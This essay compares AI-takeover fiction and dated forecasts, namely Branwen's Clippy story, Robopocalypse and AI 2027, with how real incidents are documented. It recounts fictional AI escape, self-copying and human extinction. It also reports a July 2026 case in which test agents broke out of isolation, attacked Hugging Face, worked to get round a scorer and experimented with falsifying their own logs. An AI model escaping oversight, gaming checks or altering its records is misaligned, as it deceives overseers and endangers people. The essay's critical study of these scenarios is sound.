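Real training seems to contain many such jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that models make sudden advances throughout training, and that averaging the loss over all the data into one curve hides most of them. They tested this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by how the loss on each one changed over time, the groups matched the positions of the digits. They found the skill of carrying a digit only when they also split each example's loss by the directions in which the network's weights were moving.

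Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, also found a form of grokking across ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters. The model grokked different groups of data at different times. In each case, its scores on related tests jumped after its loss on the training examples had flattened, so the training loss neither tracked nor predicted the improvement.

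This is good evidence that a bump could go unnoticed, but weaker evidence for what Branwen says happens during it. OLMoE improved in one area at a time, whereas HQU ends the night with a concept of itself as an agent, which affects everything it does afterwards. It is also doubtful whether HQU would grok at all. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports that even a standard grokking setup doesn't always work, and that grokking becomes less likely as the training data carry more information relative to the network's capacity. HQU is small by its company's standards and trains on enormous datasets, so by that account it is a poor candidate. Li and colleagues did find grokking with plentiful data, but they had to adapt the definition first.

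If HQU grokked in the strict sense, its log would be even duller than the one in Branwen's story. *ILDR* (2026) explains that generalization can improve thousands of steps after the training loss has flattened. HQU already has zero training loss on the tasks in question, so a log of training loss alone would have no bump.

Better measurements might not have helped the researcher. Li and colleagues propose two that require almost no extra resources and track the improvement closely, and a company could connect them to an alarm that wakes somebody up. But the alarm would only mean that HQU had become much better at a class of tasks, which is the reason for training it, so the researcher would probably have been delighted. Even a careful reader would find no entry in this log that signals danger.

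### From one second to one week

Branwen's headings give the time since the run began, which helps show why nobody is watching the graphs. Under "1 Second", the researcher starts a routine job to satisfy a reviewer. Within a minute he is on his way to the bars of San Francisco, expecting results by the next afternoon. By "1 Hour", HQU has found some small improvement to its own design by chance, and Branwen lists several candidates without choosing one. Under "1 Day", it has its breakthrough at three o'clock, begins to act as Clippy and copies itself to an outside computer while the researcher sleeps. He wakes once, worried about whether he left enough space for the logging, and goes back to sleep.

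HQU's run is small enough that it is believable nobody watches it. It takes less than a day and stays below the size at which companies in the story must give a month's notice and get an ethics board's approval. Meta's engineers, by contrast, were on call for a run that took two months and about a thousand processors.

The next heading, "1 Week", covers more than half of the text, and Branwen divides it by weekday:

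| Day | Clippy | People |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Steals from a new cryptocurrency | Nobody notices |
| Saturday | Buys computing power with the money | Traders find the flaw after Clippy has cashed out |
| Sunday | Spreads to about a billion devices | The researcher gets a paper accepted |
| Monday | Spreads confusion online and destroys a rival AI | The rival's managers double-check its alarm |
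| Tuesday | Starts to train a successor | Some begin to block internet addresses |
| Wednesday | Continues the training | A few realise how much computing power is out of control |
| Thursday | Brings the successor online | Operators shut down large parts of the internet |
| Friday | Makes a thousand copies of the successor | Governments and gamers try to get round the shutdown |

People are days behind events for most of the week. By the time the first of them understand the situation on Wednesday, Clippy has been on a billion devices since Sunday. Most of the warnings in the story come too late to help the characters.

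Monday is the exception. A national laboratory has an AI called LevAIthan, whose training was perhaps a hundred times the size of HQU's. Its cautious builders require humans to check its work, which slows it down. It eventually tells its managers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They don't have the authority, so they run it again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys it before they finish. The story therefore includes a timely warning and a strong opponent for Clippy, but Branwen removes both within a day and plays the scene partly for laughs.

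Calendar time also understates Clippy's advantage. By Monday it is running so many simulated tasks at once that it gains up to a billion seconds of experience every second, or about 114,000 years an hour. A day's notice would help much less against Clippy than in a war between two countries.

Even within the story, events could have moved more slowly. After its escape, Clippy considers lying low for years or decades, which would give it better odds if nobody had noticed. But it assumes that whoever trained it kept careful logs and may already be hunting for it, so it decides to hurry. Branwen calls this the biggest mistake it would ever make. If Clippy had known that nobody was reading the logs, the same opening could have led to a story with headings in years. Branwen had set out to write a hard takeoff, so he needed a reason for Clippy to choose one.

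The timestamps restrict Branwen a little, because readers can check the arithmetic. On Sunday, Clippy is spending "several hundred million dollars" at $50 million an hour. If that means between $300 million and $900 million, the money would last six to eighteen hours, and in the story it runs out by the end of that day's section.

The timing at the end of the story is harder to defend. By "1 Month", Clippy's computers on Earth are safe and it is launching missiles because of what might be among the stars. In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, one commenter objected that making new kinds of goods takes factories and physical labour. The commenter thought a quiet Clippy could order equipment and wait a month for it, but that an open attack would risk a panic in which people shut everything down. PoignardAzur added that power plants would soon stop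 once the people who supply them were dead.

Branwen answered that readers kept missing the nuclear war and the engineered plagues. He doubted that governments could switch off the internet, since Russia had spent about a decade trying to do so partially in one country. He also said that some computers need far less electricity than a whole civilisation, and that Clippy would then have "plenty of time to solve that problem".

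PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone, given the story's assumptions, but expected it to spend years afterwards rebuilding mines, refineries, power generation and computer maintenance with whatever robots it already had. Branwen's replies are more convincing about whether people could stop Clippy than about how soon it could manage without them. "Plenty of time" also fits poorly with a heading that allows a month. By PoignardAzur's estimate, the last events would belong under one of the later headings, which Branwen leaves empty.

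### Fiction made of records

Branwen's story mentions logs, but a narrator tells it and reports things that TensorBoard would not show. For example, HQU's estimate of the chance that it is Clippy has risen from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent, and the half-asleep researcher is worrying about a typo in his bibliography.

If Branwen had kept only the records, the first day would consist of little more than a line for the start of the job, the small bump at three o'clock, and later an unusually long episode ending with a reward of zero. Branwen says this ending would have surprised an auditor, if there had been one. The rest would have to come from other people's files, such as a currency exchange's list of large sales and LevAIthan's rude summary. Readers would be in the auditor's position, and many would miss the takeover. In the actual story, they know the bump matters because the narrator tells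 them.

Little significant takeover fiction seems to consist entirely of records. The best-known candidate is *Robopocalypse* (2011), Daniel H. Wilson's novel about a war against an AI called Archos. KALW's review *Bad 'Bots, Bad 'Bots, Whatcha Gonna Do?* (2011) notes that Wilson has a doctorate in robotics and compares the book's splintered structure to that of Max Brooks's earlier novel *World War Z*. After the war, according to BookPage's *Robopocalypse* (2011), a soldier named Cormac Wallace finds a black cube in which Archos stored security footage, recorded conversations and video of the humans it considered heroes.

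Wallace comments on the records throughout the novel, and he opens it with his own present-tense narration rather than a record. In that opening, which *Excerpt* (Wilson, 2011) reprints, walnut-sized robots pour out of the ground twenty minutes after the war has ended, while he prays that he'll keep his legs. Publishers Weekly's *Robopocalypse* quotes a passage from the archive in which somebody watches his own blood smear across a floor and thinks that he has just mopped that floor. A camera couldn't have recorded that thought. It might have come from testimony, since Archos extracted many of the accounts from people under torture, but the passage reads like an ordinary thriller.

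Reviewers disagreed about whether the form made the events believable. Boing Boing (2011) called the novel "utterly plausible". Strange Horizons found that the archive made it less plausible, because the same few people keep turning up in what is supposed to be an oral history gathered by a machine. For example, the little girl whose toys talk to her later becomes the key to the larger robot resistance. Readers expect early characters to matter later in a conventional novel, but the same coincidence looks suspicious in an archive of a worldwide war.

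Like other reviewers, Kara.Reviews calls the book "a robot movie in disguise", and it meets most of the demands of drama, with survivors, a small cast and a war that humans can win. A documentary form lets an author choose which documents exist, and Wilson chose exciting ones. Within the story, Archos made the selection when it filed the records of the heroes.

### The records of July 2026

Investigators have had to reconstruct a real event from records like these. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the event as a breach of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Although this was not a takeover, the reports on it show what a documentary story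 would look like if it copied the form faithfully.

A realistic AI takeover story told through documents would need documents by several authors. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on the same day in August. OpenAI had also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour.

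Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had other AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

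Branwen can set his scene at exactly 3 a.m., but the investigators' transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI supplied for twenty actions. They warn beside their graphs that the timestamps may be slightly wrong.

The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' large projects. On their third visit they learned that it was what one of the agents called itself. The report records this error in a footnote. It also puts curly brackets around reasoning that the investigators had to paraphrase because OpenAI limited how much they could quote. A novelist could imitate the footnote and the brackets, though few readers would want to read 1,300 transcripts.

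Unlike HQU's log, the transcripts include the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A writer in 2026 could therefore include some of a machine's reasoning in a log and keep the format realistic. Branwen's narrator always knows what Clippy wants, but Wijk and colleagues are cautious about motive even with this evidence. They write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" wanting to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers. They also found small faked passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts, where agents had been experimenting with ways to falsify their own records. They saw no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule out that some agents had succeeded in altering logs.

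The incident supports Branwen's assumption that nobody would be watching, but for a different reason: HQU's log held almost nothing that could have alerted anyone, while these agents left far more than anyone could read. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

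The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. Many put great effort into getting round this check, which, as far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never built.

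## Dated scenario reports

Scenario reports pick out the important events of an imagined future, explain their causes and add figures, as reports on real events do. Most people who want to know what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, for example, will read a report rather than 1,300 transcripts.

Soldiers wrote such reports before AI forecasters did. In 1978 General Sir John Hackett, a retired NATO commander, and several colleagues published *The Third World War*, a military history of an imagined war that breaks out in Europe in August 1985. Hackett wanted NATO to strengthen its conventional forces, and in the book a late round of rearmament narrowly saves western Europe.

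Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", was a blog post about the next five years of AI. Its sequel, *AI 2027*, looks much more like a government document.

### A page laid out like a briefing

*AI 2027* gives the most detail per month to the period whose dates its authors are least sure of. Its headings move in steps of about four months from "Mid 2025" to "Late 2026", then month by month from January 2027. Branwen's headings instead mark longer and longer intervals, from a second to a century. The AI Futures Project explains in an expandable box why its forecast for 2027 is less certain. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and the authors think the year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict.

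A panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. Kokotajlo and Lifland mentioned this "sliding dashboard" when they posted part of the scenario on a forum and told people to read it on the website instead. At the end of 2026, the panel shows the world's AI systems with a peak power demand of 38 gigawatts. OpenBrain, the company at the centre of the story, earns $35 billion that year and spends $40 billion on computing. These figures are guesses, unlike the measurements an office dashboard usually displays, and the panel shows each as a single value without a range.

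The scenario also has dozens of numbered footnotes and separate research supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals AI systems might have. Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people missed the supplements, which in his view turn the scenario from "cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

The authors say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they place its competitors three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional and stands for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. But the scenario also includes Nvidia, the RAND Corporation's security levels and a real nuclear power station at Tianwan, where DeepCent gets its new data centre. A reader who knows that the power station exists may find the data centre easier to believe in, though the station's existence is not evidence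 for the data centre.

### Asking what happens next

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and then working out what would follow, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process repeated. AI 2027 says the first ending wasn't chosen in advance, but the second was intended to be more hopeful. The scenario also draws on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and other actors and decide how each would respond to events.

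This is a sensible precaution against the dramatic filter. A novelist who knows that the little girl will matter to the resistance can give her an early scene, as Wilson did in *Robopocalypse*, but an author who doesn't yet know the ending has no reason to prepare for it. The exercises also help, because a player playing a rival government can refuse to make the blunder that a plot requires.

The protection is weaker in later drafts, since anyone writing the second version remembers how the first one ended. The scenario report also gives no reasons for rejecting drafts. Rejecting a draft because an event seemed unlikely probably improved the forecast, but rejecting one because little happened in it would again have favored eventful stories.

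A dated scenario is also harder to correct than a table of forecasts, where one cell can be changed, because every later month in the story depends on the earlier ones. According to Alexander in *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They left the scenario as it was because 2027 was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

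### January 2027, from claim to footnote

In the entry for January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, the successor to the model that has been speeding up its research. Several claims in the entry come with support, but the kind of support differs a great deal:

| Claim about January 2027 | Support that the authors give | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on machine-written data, filtered for quality | DeepSeek and Meta did something similar for real models | The technique exists |
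| It pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks | 20,000 workers × $100 an hour × 2,000 hours = $4 billion a year | The sum fits the workforce, but the workforce has no source |
| Agent-2 chooses experiments about as well as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile | Two papers on AI systems that propose research ideas | Some of this ability existed by 2025 |
| Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms | The takeoff supplement | A model that relies partly on the authors' estimates |

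The first and third rows work like Branwen's links, since they show that a component exists. The second row, unlike a link, lets readers change the wage or the number of workers and see whether "billions" still holds. It does, since half as many people at half the pay would still cost $1 billion.

The fourth row matters most for the plot, because everything after January depends on how much faster research becomes. *AI 2027* defines the speed-up in an expandable box. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, including the time that experiments take to run. Even an attentive, hostile reader can overlook a definition placed in a separate layer of the document. SE Gyges, who wrote a passage-by-passage critique of the scenario, took the figure to be a lead over competitors and later admitted having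 missed the definition.

In a footnote to a later month, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain how they convert faster algorithmic progress into faster AI progress overall. They assume that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI makes the first half *m* times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, overall progress becomes (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast, so January's tripling of algorithmic progress doubles the overall rate. For a fourfold speed-up, the footnote gives "roughly 2x" overall, although the formula gives 2.5. The discrepancy is small, and they call the figure an "uncertain best guess", but the written report lets readers check the calculation in a way that a film could not.

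The claim most relevant to takeover has no footnote. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped and wanted to. AI 2027 qualifies this in the main text, saying that the finding concerns ability, not desire, and that nobody knows how well Agent-2 would do as the weeks went by.

Other notes are useful because they show readers which details to ignore. In the scenario, the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026, and a footnote gives the contract type and its priority rating. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they aren't at all confident in this arrangement and "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness".

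But they don't do this consistently. When OpenBrain later moves its most sensitive work into a closed group, another footnote gives the group 250 members, including 140 capabilities researchers, ten alignment researchers and ten officials from the Department of Energy. Nobody in 2025 could have known these numbers. The authors presumably wanted to convey that only a small share of the group would work on alignment, which is a reasonable forecast, but in a footnote the exact numbers look like the result of research.

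### The model behind the date

Placing Agent-2 in January 2027 also required a forecast of when AI would reach each level of ability. The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* relies partly on METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The supplement extends the trend until AI becomes a superhuman coder, better than the best human programmers.

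The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from the blogger titotal. The model gave substantial weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than the same time as in ordinary exponential growth. Titotal argued that this assumption accounted for much of the model's result and lacked enough evidence.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the time horizon first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Then *N* doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) months, which is always less than 60, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years.

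The starting point hardly matters either. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to become a superhuman coder. On the superexponential curve, that takes 39 months. If today's systems were a thousand times worse and needed twenty doublings, it would take 53 months, only 14 more. With ordinary exponential growth, those ten extra doublings would add five years.

Early data can't easily settle which curve is right. After one year the superexponential curve has produced 2.1 doublings and the ordinary one 2, a difference that measurement noise could hide. After four years they have produced 15 and 8.

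In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that a graph they had shared contained an error. METR's measurements were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model's correct trajectory. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, calls relying on time horizons serviceable but says the approach has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace programmers, and people disagree strongly about the superexponential curve, which can change the forecast enormously.

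Lifland also explains there that he never fully trusted the old model. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks the later date looks more right. This was good judgement, but it shows that the existence of a supplement is weak evidence for a date. A footnote pointing to a model makes a date look better supported, yet one of the people who built this model was already discounting its answer.

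The team now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

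This is easier to follow, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considered too low. The same calculation gives 13 months with a starting uplift of 4 and 33 months with 1.2. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons roughly agree. The team says it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results first.

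### Causes without characters

The report form allows a plot built on details that films avoid, such as chip supplies and file sizes. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 because American export controls restrict its supply of chips. The shortage leaves DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain. In response, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model, a file of several terabytes that they can probably take only once before OpenBrain improves its security.

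The main cause in that chain is a percentage. A screenwriter would need a person to represent it, perhaps a DeepCent engineer whose experiment fails for lack of chips. *AI 2027* can just give the number, which readers of briefings are used to. The form also lets it cover a protest by 10,000 people in Washington in half a sentence, next to the job market for junior programmers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland leave the story's spies in a footnote, though in a thriller one of them would be the hero or villain. They write that several people inside the project work for foreign powers, often under coercion because they have family in China.

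A dated scenario report has less need for a few central characters than a drama does. This matters because a plausible AI takeover might result from competition between institutions, with no individual making a decisive mistake. A report can describe those pressures month by month, but a drama can hardly show them without inventing somebody to blame.

AI 2027 still has a small cast of characters, but the characters are institutions. OpenBrain "wants" to win two arms races, China "wakes up", and the models have numbered names. The scenario keeps the cast small by reducing many real companies to "others".

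### A leader and a rival

In a critique published in August 2025, Gyges argues that *AI 2027* reads like a pitch to OpenAI's investors. *AI 2027* mentions OpenBrain over a hundred times but doesn't name its American competitors. In Gyges's reading, DeepCent exists to be inferior, and OpenBrain meets just enough adversity to make its inevitable victory seem heroic. Gyges doesn't accuse Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who left over safety, of advertising for the company, but thinks he can't look beyond its own account of itself.

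The suspicion about motives is weak evidence. A scenario could suit OpenAI's investors and still be accurate, and one of this scenario's endings would ruin them along with everyone else. One reader in the discussion of Gyges's critique, *AGI Probably Not 2027*, also thought Gyges had misread OpenBrain as another name for OpenAI.

The complaint about the cast is stronger. The wish not to single out a company explains why OpenBrain has an invented name, but not why it is the only American leader. The reader who defended the invented name still thought the single leader was a strange assumption. It has also been a poor forecast. In their own assessment of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, instead of the scenario's three to nine. A story in which three or four companies overtook each other every few weeks would have been more accurate,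 though harder to follow.

Gyges argues that the cast will also lead readers to the political conclusion that safety means America winning, since the Chinese AI is always misaligned and only the American one has a chance of being safe. Gyges cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Another participant in the argument was instead encouraged that Vance didn't dismiss a pause, since American officials had seen technology as a race with China for a decade before *AI 2027*.

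AI 2027 says that it aims at predictive accuracy and that its scenario isn't "a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that its writers "emphatically" are not doing this, because they hope the events won't happen. There is little reason to doubt them, but readers can take a lesson from a story whether or not its writers intended one, whereas Hackett's readers knew what he wanted.

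An exchange under the critique suggests that the report form adds a distortion of its own. One reader found the scenario oddly flattering to Trump and Vance. A co-author replied that they had meant to depict "an incompetent, bumbling government" captured by corporate lobbyists, and apologised that this hadn't come through. The prose may be the reason, because a briefing describes a government's options, decisions and agencies in the same even tone throughout, which tends to make officials look competent. A novel could have shown the same officials interrupting each other and misreading the memo.

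The same reader complained that the world stays too normal near the end, as though the authors had preferred respectability to accuracy. The author partly sympathized. He wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would probably be wild in ways nobody had imagined and so couldn't be included, though they might have warned readers of this more clearly. He also wished that critics would write their own scenarios, so that people could compare one scenario with another.

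(Alexander's rewrite may account for only part of the drama, since he says he can't take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing.)

### Grading the first year

Events can publicly prove a scenario wrong if it gives calendar dates and numbers. Branwen's headings count from the start of a run that could happen in any year, so later events can't prove its dates wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 post, by contrast, put American chip restrictions in mid-2024 and the first AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Alexander, who was very impressed by the post overall, notes that both happened in late 2022 and that the flood of AI propaganda it predicted didn't arrive.

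In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades for the 2025 part of *AI 2027*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they estimated that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

A forecast's grade depends on whether it is judged by the final value or by the amount of change. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. By its authors' count, the score reached 74.5 percent. That is 88 percent of the predicted score but only 19 percent of the predicted gain, 2.5 points out of 13. The gain is the more informative measure, because a forecaster who predicted no change would also have come close to the final score.

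Other predictions were more accurate. The scenario predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, about four months later than in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although the authors doubt that any company had run a much larger training job than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out before the scenario.

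Taken individually, the fifteen predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. For an overall figure, the authors preferred to average within categories first, because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central. This method gives a less flattering result of 58 to 66 percent. They published the calculations in a spreadsheet.

They also judged most of the descriptive passages to be on pace, but descriptions meet that standard more easily. They concede that the paragraphs on how companies train their models were already true on the day of publication. Other passages are vague enough that readers could disagree about whether they came true. They had written that incidents as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen in real use unless users provoked them. When xAI's Grok later called itself MechaHitler,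 they weren't sure whether it counted against the prediction, because users had partly prompted it.

In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions again and put reality at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75. The higher estimate may mean that AI had sped up since February, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included SWE-bench, one of the most disappointing results in February, and removing a low score raises the average even if nothing else changes.

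The new assessment also records clear failures. The authors found their early-2026 entry, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but as far as they could tell, the mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", had not come true, because the Chinese government didn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, which they measured with a survey that showed no change. They suspect they picked a poor survey, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters who grade their own work find flaws more easily in questions that went badly.

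AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader that one low score partly reflects a revised starting estimate. The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. After a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, the team decided that this figure had been too high. Their estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the year.

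Outsiders can grade a forecast more generously than the forecasters do. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives Claude Opus 4.1 80 percent on SWE-bench in August 2025 and calls the forecast remarkably close, while the forecasters' own grading gives the same model 74.5 percent. The lower score probably counts a single attempt, while the higher one lets the model make several and takes the best. Neither score is wrong, but on the pace measure 74.5 gives 19 percent and 80 gives about 60.

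Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, analyses a survey that can be compared with *AI 2027*'s predictions for the same year. The respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81, so many other forecasters made the same overestimate as *AI 2027*. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was roughly right about the leading company's revenue. That is a real success, though a short-range one, because *AI 2027* was published only nine months before the end of the year.

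### What the pace leaves out

Kokotajlo uses the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those months become 32 and 51, so the same events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. (The authors then moved the range slightly later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down.)

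The calculation assumes that the events in *AI 2027* will happen in the same order, only more slowly. To account for this, the method includes a step for judging whether the world is roughly on track or heading somewhere else, but that step produces no number. China's failure to wake up could mean that the scenario is running late or that it was wrong about China, and a figure of 75 percent doesn't distinguish between the two.

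It also provides little information about the takeover. In Alexander's summary, China steals the leading American model, the two countries cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. These events depend on what goals AI systems develop and whether anyone notices in time. A reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that revenue and test scores can be graded strictly, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

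The early grades have some bearing on the later events. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, a takeover by 2030 would be much less likely, so progress at 75 percent of the predicted pace leaves a takeover possible but doesn't make it probable. Someone could forecast OpenAI's revenue accurately and still be wrong about whether its models will ever deceive their makers. The deception and takeover, which draw readers and which a film would keep, get no support from the figures that can be checked. The race ending finishes with human extinction, so nobody could grade the forecast if it came true.

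## Who could have written the record

A real report on a disaster has an author who survived, had access to the evidence and knew how things had turned out. The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in met all three conditions. A takeover that kills everyone leaves nobody to write the report, so a writer who follows documentary form strictly needs a survivor, just as a film needs one for the audience to follow.

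Surviving the takeover isn't enough to write the record, because somebody who spent it in a bunker would know how it ended but very little about why. Logs and memos from before the end don't need an author who outlives it, but somebody still has to find, select and arrange them. In *Robopocalypse*, the machine did much of that work. A writer could go further and make the machine the author of the whole report, though none of the four works from 2022 to 2025 openly does so.

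### Sentences that nobody could write at the time

In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians constantly describe one event in terms of a later one, using what he called *narrative sentences*. One of his examples was "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." A witness who saw everything that happened in 1618 still couldn't have written that sentence, because nobody knew then how long the war would last.

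Takeover stories depend on narrative sentences, which describe an event in light of what happened later. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain continues despite warnings, the AI Futures Project writes of December 2027 that "in retrospect, this was probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. At the time, people are enjoying the holidays, a booming economy and the new apps on their phones. Another example is Branwen's remark that Clippy's decision to hurry was the biggest mistake it would ever make. A training log can't contain a narrative sentence, because the software writes each entry before the next event happens.

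Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more likely. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had read that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when what they had read was false.

Selection adds to the effect. Suppose a company's engineers see 200 strange results in a year, five of which are traces of a system hiding something. An engineer reading them as they arrive sees one real trace in every forty results. A historian writing afterwards describes the five and leaves out most of the other 195, so the reader wonders how anyone could have missed the five.

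*AI 2027* does include some of the 195. People in the story remember earlier scares about bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes that came to nothing, so they ignore the few who warn that the AI is gathering power. The evidence for those warnings is only circumstantial, but the reader already knows they are right.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their story orderly on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the website for their book, they write that real history often makes little sense to the people living through it. For example, the world learned about the atomic bomb on the morning it heard that one had been used on Japan. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would find such speed less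 believable.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the site, they admit more generally that they expect the true future to be full of messy details that would strain belief in a story, much as social media and obesity would be hard to explain to somebody in 1925. They therefore call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic". The same presumably applies to scenario reports, where phrases such as "in response" connect events whose causes people at the time would have argued about.

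### Branwen's empty headings

Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* has a narrator who knows everything and never explains how. At one point he translates a Japanese word for "merely human readers", which implies that he has other readers too. He also mentions that a relevant paper came out in a journal two years later, which is long after the missiles if he is counting from the night of the run. The translation is probably a joke about amateur anime subtitles and the date is probably a slip, but a reader could take them as clues that a machine is telling the story.

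People drop out of the story quietly, and no scene shows anyone dying. The researcher last appears on Monday, sending a crushing reply to somebody online. On the second Friday, Branwen describes swarms of tiny machines that devour humans, then lists things that people are supposed to do and often don't, from brushing their teeth to protecting nuclear arsenals against hackers. In a long mock-philosophical passage that follows, he argues that Clippy's successor only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and he ends by adding in brackets that the deaths are real.

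Under "1 Month", Clippy's computers are safe from everything on Earth, so it turns to the stars. It believes that the universe is empty, but it "can't be 100.00% sure, and the rewards are astronomical", so it launches the remaining missiles. It reasoned the same way on the first night, when it felt sure that nobody had detected it, but not 100.00 percent sure, and the rewards were enormous, so it hurried.

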